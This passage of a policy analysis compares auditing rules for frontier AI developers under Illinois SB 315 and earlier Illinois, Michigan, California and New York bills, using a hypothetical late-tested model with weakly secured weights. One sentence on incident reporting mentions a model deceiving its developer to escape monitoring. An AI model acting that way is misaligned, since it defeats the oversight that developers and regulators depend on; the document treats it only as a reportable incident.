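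The act also sets no express limit on an auditor selling other services to the developer. A consultancy could help write a safety framework, design the sign-off procedure for releases and then audit both. The audit would include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, so the consultancy would be assessing controls it had helped design. The attorney general might argue that such an audit was not "independent", as the act requires, but the act does not define that word either. The Massachusetts certificate would disclose recent consulting work, and the ban on dependence might exclude a firm that earned much of its income from such work.

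SB 315 also does not impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. Someone could leave a developer's safety team in December and lead the developer's audit in January, assessing decisions she helped to make. If she still owned shares in the company, she would have to disclose them, but they might not disqualify her new employer. An auditor's employee could also negotiate a job with a developer while auditing it. New York's bill addresses that risk by allowing the state office to bar verifiers' employees from working for a frontier developer for a period after they leave. A similar waiting period for people coming from developers would be harder to impose, because many of the people who know enough about frontier model safety to audit it learned it at these companies.

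Some of these limits could come to apply in Illinois because the audit clause also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If the profession adopts standards for this work that include rotation or waiting periods, auditors may have to follow them without any change in the law. The act doesn't expressly give any agency the power to write such rules, but the Illinois Emergency Management Agency can recommend changes to the act in a yearly report. The first report is due by 1 January 2029, a year after the audit requirement begins.

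## What must the auditor check and certify?

The 2025 bills, Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668, would have the auditor answer three questions, mainly about whether the developer followed its own safety framework. SB 315 requires a seven-part report that covers more legal duties and also assesses the developer's internal controls. None of the three bills requires the auditor to decide whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low.

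### The three questions in the 2025 bills

Under HB 3506, as first filed with the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor's report would have covered:

- whether the developer had complied with its safety and security protocol, including any instances of "noncompliance or ambiguous compliance";
- any instances where the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to tell;
- any instances where the auditor believed the developer may have broken the bill's rules on false statements or redaction.

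The redaction rules would have required a company to keep the full version of any redacted document for five years and to describe what it had removed and why. An auditor with access to the full version could tell whether the company had removed a trade secret or just embarrassing information.

Michigan's HB 4668 has nearly the same three questions but leaves out "ambiguous compliance", as did the unadopted amendment to Illinois's HB 3506 that Representative Didech filed in April 2025. The omission matters when a rule is clear but the evidence isn't. Suppose the framework requires a test and the company says it ran one, but the log has disappeared. Under the original HB 3506, the auditor could have reported this as ambiguous compliance. The Michigan bill has no obvious place for it, since the rule is clear and the auditor can't show that the company broke it.

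The three questions also omit several of the bills' requirements. Both bills would require a published risk report every 90 days and test records detailed enough for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests. The audit would cover either requirement only if the developer had also written it into its protocol. Otherwise, the auditor would have to report that a risk report was misleading, but not that one was missing. The auditor also wouldn't have to check whether the protocol covered every subject the bill lists.

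### The seven parts of an SB 315 report

The final text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor's report to include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements of the section;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for them and any recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
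- the people involved in the audit;
- their conflicts of interest, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts;
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results".

SB 315 does not define "substantially" or "material", so the auditor decides which instances of noncompliance are too minor to report. The 2025 bills would require the auditor to report every instance, so a form filed a day late could appear alongside a skipped safety test.

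The developer's duty is stricter than the standard the auditor applies. Section 10 of the act requires a large developer to comply with its framework, while the auditor reports whether it has substantially complied. An auditor could therefore truthfully report substantial compliance by a developer that had broken the law through a minor breach of its framework.

Requiring a rationale for deviations is useful because it may help readers distinguish a mistake from a decision. For example, a developer could miss a test because an engineer misread the release date or because management decided not to wait.

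The assessment of internal controls has no counterpart in the 2025 bills. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act doesn't define internal controls. The act also refers to senior personnel responsible for "such implementation", though the clause doesn't mention any implementation before that. DLA Piper takes this to mean implementation of the framework, which seems right. Latham & Watkins suggests that an auditor might examine controls such as a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, escalation procedures for incidents and periodic internal reviews of compliance.

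An auditor may find large gaps in how companies oversee risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0 percent on involving internal audit. The scores reflect only what companies had written down, so some may have had better controls than their documents suggested, which an auditor with access to internal records could check.

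### Which duties fall inside the audit?

SB 315 requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. Some summaries describe a broader audit. Latham & Watkins writes of substantial compliance with the act's requirements, and McDermott of compliance with "the Illinois law". On that reading, the auditor would also check incident reporting (section 15) and whistleblower protection (section 20).

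Section 10 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so the audit includes that check, but the section also contains other duties. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* is therefore too narrow in describing auditors ensuring compliance with the framework, as is the law firm Akerman in describing a check on whether developers follow their stated protocols. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "the Act's framework requirements", which is accurate only if the phrase means everything in section 10. DLA Piper describes an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks, which is closest to the text.

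| Developer's duty | Audit under HB 3506 and HB 4668 | Audit under SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its own framework | Included | Included |
| Address the required subjects in the framework | Not included | Included |
| Publish material changes to the framework within 30 days | Not included | Included |
| Publish risk or transparency reports | Not included | Included |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use of models | No such duty | Included |
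| Avoid false or misleading statements | Included, for documents the bill requires | Included, wherever the developer makes them |
| Follow the rules on redaction | Included | Included |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No such duty | Not included |
| Protect whistleblowers | Not included | Not included |

A developer can bring some of the excluded duties into the SB 315 audit by writing them into its own framework. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer also commits there to reporting these incidents to the state within 72 hours, a late report violates both the framework and section 15, and the auditor has to consider it. A developer could avoid this by leaving the deadline out of its framework, although section 15 would still apply.

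Because the rules about the audit are themselves in section 10, a literal reading requires the auditor to report on whether the developer hired a competent auditor with no financial interest in it. She would therefore have to assess her own eligibility. More usefully, from the second year she would also check whether the developer published the previous audit report on time.

The rule on false statements is the hardest part of the section to audit fully. It covers any materially false or misleading statement by a developer about catastrophic risk from its models, which could include an executive's remark in an interview. The act doesn't specify how many of a company's public statements the auditor must examine.

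### One framework under both designs

Suppose a developer's framework contains three rules:

- Staff must ask every new model 200 questions about dangerous pathogens before release.
- If the model answers more than 95 percent correctly, the company must hold the release until it has installed a filter.
- The company will protect the model's weights with "appropriate" security.

The company releases a model on 3 June but doesn't run the test until 10 June, when the model scores 88 percent. Outside biologists believe a model scoring above 60 percent could give real help to someone making a weapon. Any of 900 employees can copy the weights with just a password.

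#### The late test

Under the 2025 bills, the auditor would report an instance of noncompliance if a developer's framework required a test before release and staff ran it a week after release. The auditor wouldn't have to decide how much this mattered.

The SB 315 auditor has to decide whether the delay was a material deviation. She might consider it minor because the score was below 95 percent, so the company would have released the model anyway. Another auditor might consider it material because the company released the model without knowing its score, which the rule was meant to prevent. The act would support either view. An auditor who considers the delay material must describe it, explain the reason and include any recommendations, such as a software lock that blocks untested releases. If she considers it minor, she may leave it out of the list of deviations, but it could still appear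 in her assessment of internal controls because nobody at the company stopped the release.

The late test may have caused another breach. SB 315 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results no later than the release, and on 3 June the company had no result to publish. Its transparency report was false if it described the test as complete. If the report omitted the test, the company could argue that it had no assessment to summarize yet, but an auditor might reasonably reject that argument because it would let a company avoid disclosure by testing late.

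#### The promise of appropriate security

Under the 2025 bills, the auditor would report that she couldn't tell whether the company had kept this promise because "appropriate" was too vague. Readers would learn that the company had made no commitment an outsider could check.

SB 315 has no matching clause. The auditor could accept the company's view that a password is appropriate and report no deviation. She could also apply her own standard, based on how other companies protect valuable data, but the company would probably dispute that standard.

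A stricter auditor could report the passage as a deviation from section 10 itself, because the act requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", and the word "appropriate" doesn't describe any practice. This argument works best against a promise as empty as the one in the example. Two paragraphs of general language about security would probably satisfy the act, which, unlike the 2025 bills, doesn't require developers to describe their procedures "in detail".

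The auditor could also make the promise testable before she begins. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes translating a framework's commitments into specific controls and then testing a random set of them. Here the controls might require two people to approve every copy of the weights and a manager to review the access list each quarter. The result would be much clearer, but if the company writes the controls, it can define "appropriate" as whatever it already does.

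Unclear wording in a framework has already caused a public dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. An auditor under the 2025 bills could have reported the passage as unclear without deciding who was right. Under SB 315, the auditor would have to choose an interpretation before deciding whether the company had deviated from its framework. The auditor might also have to consider whether the clarification was a material change, which the company would have to publish and justify.

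#### The high threshold

Neither auditor would have to mention that 95 percent may be far too high. HB 3506 would have made the company publish its justification for the threshold, and HB 4668 would require "any justification", but neither bill would have the auditor assess it. The SB 315 auditor would check whether the framework describes how the company defines its thresholds and whether the company followed that description. The auditor could report a deviation if the company promised in its framework to consult biologists and didn't, but the company would probably pass if it consulted them and ignored their advice.

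The auditor could still have to consider the threshold, but only if the company made claims about it. Suppose the company announced that the model could not meaningfully help anyone make a weapon, while an internal memo agreed with the biologists. Both designs prohibit misleading statements, although the 2025 bills cover only those that a developer makes knowingly, and only in or about the documents they require. SB 315 has neither limit, but it exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. To judge whether the claim was reasonable, the auditor would need some view of how dangerous the model was.

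### Should auditors also judge adequacy?

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, and Illinois requires only a compliance audit. Capitol News Illinois reported that Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's chief sponsor, said the audits were meant to ensure compliance.

The best argument for stopping there is that there is no agreed way to measure adequacy. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk, linking a model's capabilities to those levels and choosing suitable safeguards. If the auditor in the example had to choose the right threshold, she might say 60 percent while an equally qualified colleague said 80. They would be much more likely to agree that a test on 10 June came after a release on 3 June.

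Industry groups objected that even the compliance audit required too much judgment. CBS News quoted a representative of TechNet, a trade group, as saying that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice complained that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight". The signed act does not contain the first phrase. The second is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and an auditor could document a late test without interpreting that phrase. Both objections would be much stronger against an audit of adequacy.

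An adequacy audit would also give a private firm, which the developer had chosen and was paying, part of the decision about how much risk the public has to accept. Legislators or a public agency would have a better claim to make that decision.

A compliance audit can be valuable even if it doesn't assess whether the developer's safety framework is adequate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the practical effect of safety frameworks depends on how well and how fully companies implement them, and outside assessments of compliance have so far been limited.

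The main argument against a compliance-only audit is that many frameworks don't demand much. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development. The researchers concluded that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

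Those scores have limitations. The criteria come largely from industries with decades of experience, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a new field. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so better practices already exist for at least some of the weak areas.

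A compliance audit could also encourage companies to promise less. In the example, the company could avoid a finding next year by running the test on time, or by changing "before release" to "around the time of release". SB 315 would require the company to publish a material change but wouldn't prevent it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without clear justification. They also warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could lower their standards together.

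A clean report may mislead people who don't know what the auditor checked. Homewood and colleagues warn that compliance reviews can create a false sense of security, and that reviews of very vague commitments may become box-ticking exercises. The company in the example could receive a report of substantial compliance while 900 people had access to the weights and the threshold was 35 points above the level that worried biologists.

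Someone other than the auditor could judge adequacy, and HB 3506 would have left part of that task to the courts. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the "quality" of its protocol, how its risk management compared with other developers', and whether the benefits to society outweighed the risk. HB 4668 and SB 315 have no such clause. Akerman describes the Illinois approach as requiring transparency and leaving judgment to the public and others, or "buyer beware". That may work for a large corporate customer with its own security experts, but the people at risk from a biological weapon may not be customers.

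The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance with EU law, includes an adequacy standard. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory's framework must aim to ensure that systemic risks from the signatory's models "are acceptable". In a summary of the code, the law firm BCLP lists doubts about a framework's adequacy and doubts about adherence to it as separate reasons to assess risks more often. Someone still has to decide what "acceptable" means, so adequacy remains hard to measure.

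The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. If a state required a filter for any model scoring above 60 percent, an auditor could check compliance without having to choose the threshold, which the state would have to defend.

SB 315's lack of an adequacy test is therefore understandable, but its omission of the question about unclear passages is harder to explain. An auditor doesn't need a theory of acceptable risk to report that she can't check a promise of "appropriate" security, and such reports would make vague wording less attractive to companies. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to highlight commitments that need clearer definition. SB 315 doesn't prevent an auditor from doing this voluntarily, but the company paying her might not want her to.

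### What does the lead auditor certify?

The 2025 bills don't require the auditor to sign or certify anything. SB 315 requires the lead auditor to sign and certify the results, but it doesn't name an assurance level. The signature could mean that the auditor found positive evidence of substantial compliance, or only that the auditor noticed nothing to contradict it. SB 315 also calls for a "description" of whether the developer substantially complied, rather than a formal opinion.

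Homewood and colleagues group the evidence a reviewer might use into four tiers, and reviewers can be more confident in their findings as they go deeper. The late test shows how much the choice of evidence matters:

- Structural sources include organization charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers. If a manager has signed a statement that staff ran every test on time, the auditor would probably miss the problem.
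- Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. An email approving the release on 3 June and a test report dated 10 June would reveal it.
- Operational sources include staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a process from start to finish. These might reveal that someone had put an earlier date on the test report.
- Technical sources include system logs and evaluation results. The logs could show when the test actually ran and which version of the model staff had tested.

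An auditor could sign a report of substantial compliance after examining the logs or after reading only the manager's statement. Readers would have to check the report's sections on method and information reviewed to tell which. The word "audit" is a small clue to the level of assurance, since Homewood and colleagues note that audits typically provide more than reviews. The act's reference to generally accepted auditing standards might be a firmer guide, depending on which standards apply. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a report from January 2026, proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that would show readers at once how much confidence an auditor was claiming.

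SB 315 allows a thorough audit but doesn't clearly require one. The auditor's right of access covers necessary "materials", which should include logs and emails. The act doesn't expressly give her a right to interview staff, and "materials" doesn't obviously cover what employees remember. An auditor who wants interviews should probably secure them in her contract.

The act also doesn't specify what period the certificate covers. A finding that the company's controls were in place on the day of the audit is much weaker than a finding that they worked all year, because a company can fix problems just before the auditor arrives. This could matter most in the first audits. The framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028, and the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An audit completed that January could cover only a few weeks of compliance and perhaps no model release.

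## Who sees the auditor's report, and what happens if it finds a breach?

Under SB 315, the auditor can read the developer's full records, but the public gets a redacted copy of the report, and state officials apparently get the same copy. If the report describes a breach, there is no automatic consequence, and the attorney general decides whether to sue for a fine. The two 2025 bills, Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668, would have let the attorney general read the full report and ask a court to order the developer to change what it was doing.

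| Text | Publication | What the attorney general may see | Maximum fine | Court orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 3506, as introduced | Within 90 days of the report's completion | Full report | $1 million | Yes |
| HB 3506, amendment of April 2025 | None clearly required | Full report | $1 million | Yes |
| HB 4668 | Within 90 days of the report's completion | Full report | $1 million per violation | Yes |
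| SB 315 | Within 30 days of the developer receiving the report | Redacted report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Not mentioned |

### What may the auditor read and keep?

All three bills give the auditor access to whatever materials are reasonably necessary for the audit. SB 315 also lets a developer impose "security protocols" on the auditor. The developer may require confidentiality, make the auditor read documents on its premises, and restrict the auditor from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing materials.

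The first version of the AI text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, gave the auditor access to unredacted materials but did not list these restrictions. Senator Mary Edly-Allen added the list eight days later in a second amendment.

Some restrictions are reasonable. In the earlier example, the auditor would read 200 questions about dangerous pathogens and learn that 900 employees could copy the model's weights with just a password. If she took those records home, a thief could steal them from her laptop instead of from the developer. She might also work for a rival developer next month.

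An auditor needs to keep evidence of what she reviewed. Suppose she reads a log at the developer's office showing that staff ran the pathogen test on 10 June, a week after the release. The developer later insists that the log showed 1 June. If she could not copy the log or take notes, she has only her memory of it. A lenient auditor would also benefit from the lack of records, because nobody could check her files to see whether she had opened the log.

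The developer might not keep the log either. HB 3506 and HB 4668 would require developers to keep their tests and results for five years. SB 315 has no such rule; it requires the developer to keep the audit report and any information it redacts from published documents, but not the records the auditor relied on. A developer could apparently forbid the auditor from copying the log and later delete it without violating the act.

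One possible compromise is for the developer to keep a sealed file of everything the auditor relied on, while the auditor keeps a digital fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents. The fingerprint would reveal no secrets, but it would show later whether the file was still the one the auditor had read. SB 315 allows this arrangement but does not require it, so an auditor who wants it would have to negotiate it before starting work.

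The act also doesn't say how strict the restrictions may be or require them to be proportionate, though it lists the interests they may protect, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. An auditor could argue that a ban on all notes denied her real access, or that it stopped her from following generally accepted auditing standards, which the act also requires. If the developer disagreed, she could refuse to sign the report, or she could describe the restrictions in its section on method so that readers could decide how much to trust her conclusion.

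### What does the public get?

HB 3506, as introduced, and HB 4668 would require the developer to publish the report within 90 days of its completion. SB 315 requires the developer to post a "high-level summary" of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report.

Representative Daniel Didech's unadopted amendment to Illinois HB 3506 apparently would have ended publication of the auditor's report. It would have replaced the 90-day rule with a requirement that the developer keep the report for five years and let the attorney general inspect it. Another clause still referred to audit information that the developer was "required to publish" under the replaced rule. Didech probably meant to remove the publication requirement and missed this cross-reference, since the amendment contained a complete new rule. Without publication, the public would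 have learned of a breach only if the attorney general acted on the report or someone leaked it.

SB 315 lets the developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, unless the description would itself reveal too much.

In the example, the developer would struggle to justify redacting the late test, because the date of a test is hardly a trade secret and the developer has already published the rule that staff broke. But it could reasonably redact the finding about the weights, at least until it had fixed the problem, because explaining how any of 900 people could copy the model would help a thief. The redaction rules may therefore hide some of the most serious findings for good reasons.

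A developer may also redact findings for bad reasons, because nobody outside the company approves the redactions before publication. The auditor finishes the report before the developer redacts it. The next year's auditor should check whether the redactions were lawful, but if they weren't, readers would have had the wrong version for a year. HB 4668 and Didech's amendment would also have let the auditor redact the report. She could have used this to protect her own methods, but not to restore anything the developer had removed.

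The developer also writes the summary, and could say that the auditor found substantial compliance without mentioning the late test in the report. SB 315 prohibits materially false or misleading statements in the summary, and readers can compare it with the published report unless the relevant passage is blacked out.

### What does the state get?

Under the 2025 bills, a developer could redact the published audit report but had to keep the full version for five years and let the attorney general inspect it on request. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the same access and, according to the California Legislature, exempted the report from public-records requests.

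SB 315 was similar at first. The amendment of 11 May would have let officials request the report "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". A second Illinois General Assembly *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, replaced those words. Under the new text, the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency receive a redacted copy and can request access to the report "with redactions", which are allowed on the same grounds as in the published version.

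The same amendment exempted from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of the report that either office holds, even though the new access rule does not require the developer to give the offices an unredacted copy.

This is not simply a phrase left over from the earlier text, because the exemption in the 11 May amendment did not mention unredacted audit reports. There are at least three possible explanations:

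- The exemption may be a precaution. A full copy could reach the attorney general through a lawsuit, from an employee or because a developer handed it over voluntarily. The next item on the list exempts auditors' notes and work papers "to the extent such materials come into the possession" of officials, and the act has no procedure for requesting those either.
- It may be a drafting mistake. Someone may have written the exemption on the assumption that officials would still see everything. The list contains at least one other slip: it refers to employee reports under section 30, but the rules on those reports are in section 20.
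- Officials may have a right to more than the redacted copy. Developers must send them that copy anyway, so a separate right to request the same document would be almost pointless. Courts usually try to give every clause some effect, and the attorney general could argue that this one must allow a fuller version.

The first explanation seems the most likely because it gives the exemption a purpose and keeps the ordinary meaning of "with redactions". The third has some merit, but it is hard to reconcile with an amendment that deleted the words giving officials nearly full access.

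The amendment gives no reason for either change. WTTW reported that the changes that week dealt partly with protecting proprietary information, which could explain the narrower access but not the exemption. The sponsor's press release, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* (Illinois Senate Democrats), describes companies publishing redacted reports, which fits any of the three explanations. A judge who found the wording ambiguous could also consult the floor debates of 21 and 27 May. Senators had little time to notice the problem, because they passed the bill two days after Edly-Allen filed the amendment.

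The 2025 bills would have allowed the attorney general to *inspect* the full report, which need not involve sending a copy anywhere. The developer could have required officials to read it on its premises, as SB 315 lets developers require of auditors. That would address the objections developers can raise that every extra copy increases the risk of a leak and that a state office is an attractive target for hackers.

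The limit matters most when the redacted finding is serious. In the example, the attorney general would see a black bar where the auditor had described the weights, perhaps with a note that it concealed security details. The office could sue and then ask the court to make the developer produce the full report, but it would first need some reason to suspect a breach. An employee could provide that reason. SB 315 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about what they reasonably believe is the developer's violation of the act.

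The act does at least require the developer to keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If "a frontier model" means one covered by the audit, a developer that withdraws that model in 2030 must keep the report until 2035. If it means any of the developer's frontier models, the period might not end while the company is in business.

### Must the auditor warn anyone?

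SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to tell the state, including the attorney general, about a dangerous discovery. If she learned about the 900 employees in March and delivered her report in September, the developer could wait until October to publish it, and the public version might omit the finding.

The separate duty to report critical safety incidents would rarely fill this gap. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the act's definition, weak security is not an incident, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. However, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt.

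An auditor who voluntarily warned the state might also break her contract. The developer may impose confidentiality requirements, and the act makes no exception for speaking to officials. Its whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees, and she works for someone else.

The 2025 bills might have protected an auditor who reported a risk to the authorities. The Michigan bill counts contractors "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing a critical risk" as employees, and forbids a developer from retaliating against them for reporting such a risk to the authorities. Didech's amendment would have barred contracts that stopped similar contractors from going to the government. Neither text mentions auditors in these clauses, but an auditor who examined a company's handling of biological weapons risk could plausibly qualify as one of these contractors.

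If auditors had a duty to warn, employees might speak less freely to them, and an anxious auditor might report every minor problem. Legislators could limit the duty to breaches that create an immediate danger, or give the developer a few days to fix the problem first. Even without a duty to warn, a provision allowing auditors to contact the attorney general despite a confidentiality agreement would help.

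### When will the first reports appear?

The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year later than under the 11 May amendment. The delay gives auditors time to prepare and gives developers a year of publishing transparency reports on new models before audits become mandatory.

The act sets a date from which developers must hire auditors, but no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and the 30 days for publication begin only when the developer receives the report. If "annually" means once per calendar year, a developer could hire an auditor on 1 December 2028. If the auditor delivered the report on 1 October 2029, the developer could publish it on 31 October 2029, almost 22 months after the requirement began. The attorney general might object that the developer had not "performed" an audit until it was finished.

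A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has a little more time. If its revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2028, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and need a framework immediately, but the audit requirement would not apply until 1 April.

From 2027, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Anyone can compare that list with the reports on the companies' websites, although a missing report in 2028 may only mean that the audit is still under way. The agency's first yearly report to legislators, due by 1 January 2029, may have few or no audits to draw on.

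### What can the attorney general do about a breach?

An adverse audit report carries no penalty of its own under SB 315. The act does penalize several things that such a report might describe or accompany, including:

- failing to follow the developer's own framework;
- failing to have a third party perform an independent audit as required;
- failing to publish or send a required document, such as the redacted report;
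- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance.

The penalty can be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, depending on its severity. The attorney general would have to prove the late test in court, and the developer could dispute the auditor's account. The act doesn't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations, but if the developer ignores them and tests late again, the second late test would be a new violation.

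Skipping the audit and breaking the framework are separate violations, so a developer can't avoid every penalty by refusing to be audited. A missing audit is also easy to prove, since the attorney general doesn't need internal records to discover that no auditor was hired. But the fines could still give a developer a reason to avoid an audit. Suppose a company knows it has broken its framework five times. If each breach counted as a separate violation, an honest report could expose it to fines of up to $13 million ($1 million for the first breach and $3 million for each of the other four). Skipping the audit would cost at most $1 million in the first year, but it would also make an investigation more likely, and that might uncover the breaches anyway.

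None of these sums is large for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for any bigger company. Bad publicity or the loss of a large customer might well cost more, so publishing the report is an important penalty in itself, though heavy redaction weakens it.

The 2025 bills had lower maximum fines but a stronger remedy. Both would let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order requiring someone to do something or stop doing it. In the example, a judge could order the developer to restrict access to the weights within a week. SB 315 doesn't mention injunctions. A developer that left the password system in place might face further fines, but the attorney general would need a power under another law to make it change the system. The act leaves any such powers intact.

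HB 3506 and HB 4668 would have gone further by letting the attorney general seek an injunction when a developer's activities posed an imminent threat of catastrophe, apparently even if the developer had broken none of the bills' other rules. This would have covered one danger that a compliance audit can miss. In the example, the model scored 88 percent, below the threshold, but might still have been dangerous enough for a court to order the developer to withdraw it. The attorney general would have needed strong evidence that the danger was imminent, but not proof that the developer had violated its own threshold.

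None of these three bills penalizes an auditor for carelessness. SB 315's fines, unlike SB 1047's, apply only to developers, as does its rule against misleading statements. An auditor who certified the test date without checking the log would risk her reputation and perhaps a claim by her client, though a client given an undeservedly clean report would have little reason to complain.

### Can people who are harmed sue?

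To win a negligence case against a developer, an injured person generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. As Didech introduced it in the Illinois General Assembly, HB 3506 would have allowed a court assessing reasonable care to consider how closely the developer followed its own protocol and how responsibly it informed the public about critical risks. Because these factors were "relevant but not conclusive", an audit report would have helped the injured person if it listed several breaches, or the developer if it found none, but would not have decided the case.

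The victim would still have had to prove that the breach caused the harm. If an attacker used the model in the example to make a weapon, the late test might not matter, because the developer would have released the model anyway. The finding about the weights could matter a great deal if the attacker had stolen them with an employee's password.

Neither HB 4668 nor SB 315 has a clause on negligence. SB 315 also states that nothing in it creates a private right of action, which is a right for individuals or companies to sue over a violation of the act itself. The 11 May amendment did not include that statement. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary.

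Someone injured in an attack could still sue the developer for negligence, because the enacted Illinois text also preserves rights and remedies under existing law. Her lawyers could cite the published audit report and ask the court to order the developer to hand over the full version, which it would have had to keep. They could argue that a careful company follows its own safety rules. The developer would probably reply that its framework was more cautious than the law required. Without HB 3506's list of factors, the judge would have to decide how much weight to give the lawyers' argument.

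A customer who bought access to the model because of a misleading audit summary might have a claim under contract or consumer law, but could not sue under SB 315 itself. People exposed to the risk but not yet harmed would probably have no claim, though they could read the redacted report and ask the attorney general to act.

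## Why did Illinois enact an audit when California and New York dropped theirs?

California legislators removed the audit from SB 53 as a concession to the bill's opponents, and New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement before it was finalized. Illinois legislators faced similar opposition but rewrote the audit clause and kept it. They also had public support from OpenAI and Anthropic for a bill with an audit requirement, which California's legislators seem to have lacked.

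### California added an audit and removed it seven weeks later

SB 53 relied on disclosure alone when it reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 16 July 2025. The committee added a yearly third-party audit, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed. According to the committee, the auditor would have assessed whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

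Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill despite renewed objections from the tech industry. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill was based on developers defining their own protocols, publishing them and then having to follow them. An audit would have shown whether developers were following the protocols they had published.

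The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also relied on the expert working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group recommended third-party assessment, but its arguments fit model evaluation better than a compliance audit. In the passages the committee quoted, the group wrote that thousands of outsiders were willing to look for risks, that they had more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and that they had no commercial ties to the developer. A single auditor whom the developer hires and pays has none of these advantages.

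The audit requirement stayed in the bill until 5 September. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists its removal first among 13 changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, which would have left auditors unprotected even if the audit requirement had remained.

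The analysis doesn't identify who objected to the audit or why. A shortage of auditors was probably not the only objection, because the 2030 start date already allowed more than four years to train them.

Dropping the audit didn't satisfy all of the bill's critics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. Three other business groups wanted further amendments, although the committee cautioned that some organizations might not have had time to update their positions. OpenAI had also warned that the bill could stifle innovation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that this warning looked even weaker now that the audit was gone.

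### When did New York's audit disappear?

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote in July 2026 that New York had "initially passed" an audit requirement that was later quietly stripped after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. The first California analysis appears to support the claim that the requirement initially passed. In that analysis, from July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the RAISE Act had recently passed both houses in New York, and called its independent audits of compliance arguably the most significant difference from SB 53.

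But the committee's footnote links to the bill's "A" print. New York adds a letter each time legislators amend a bill, so the version that passed in June could have been a later one without the audit requirement.

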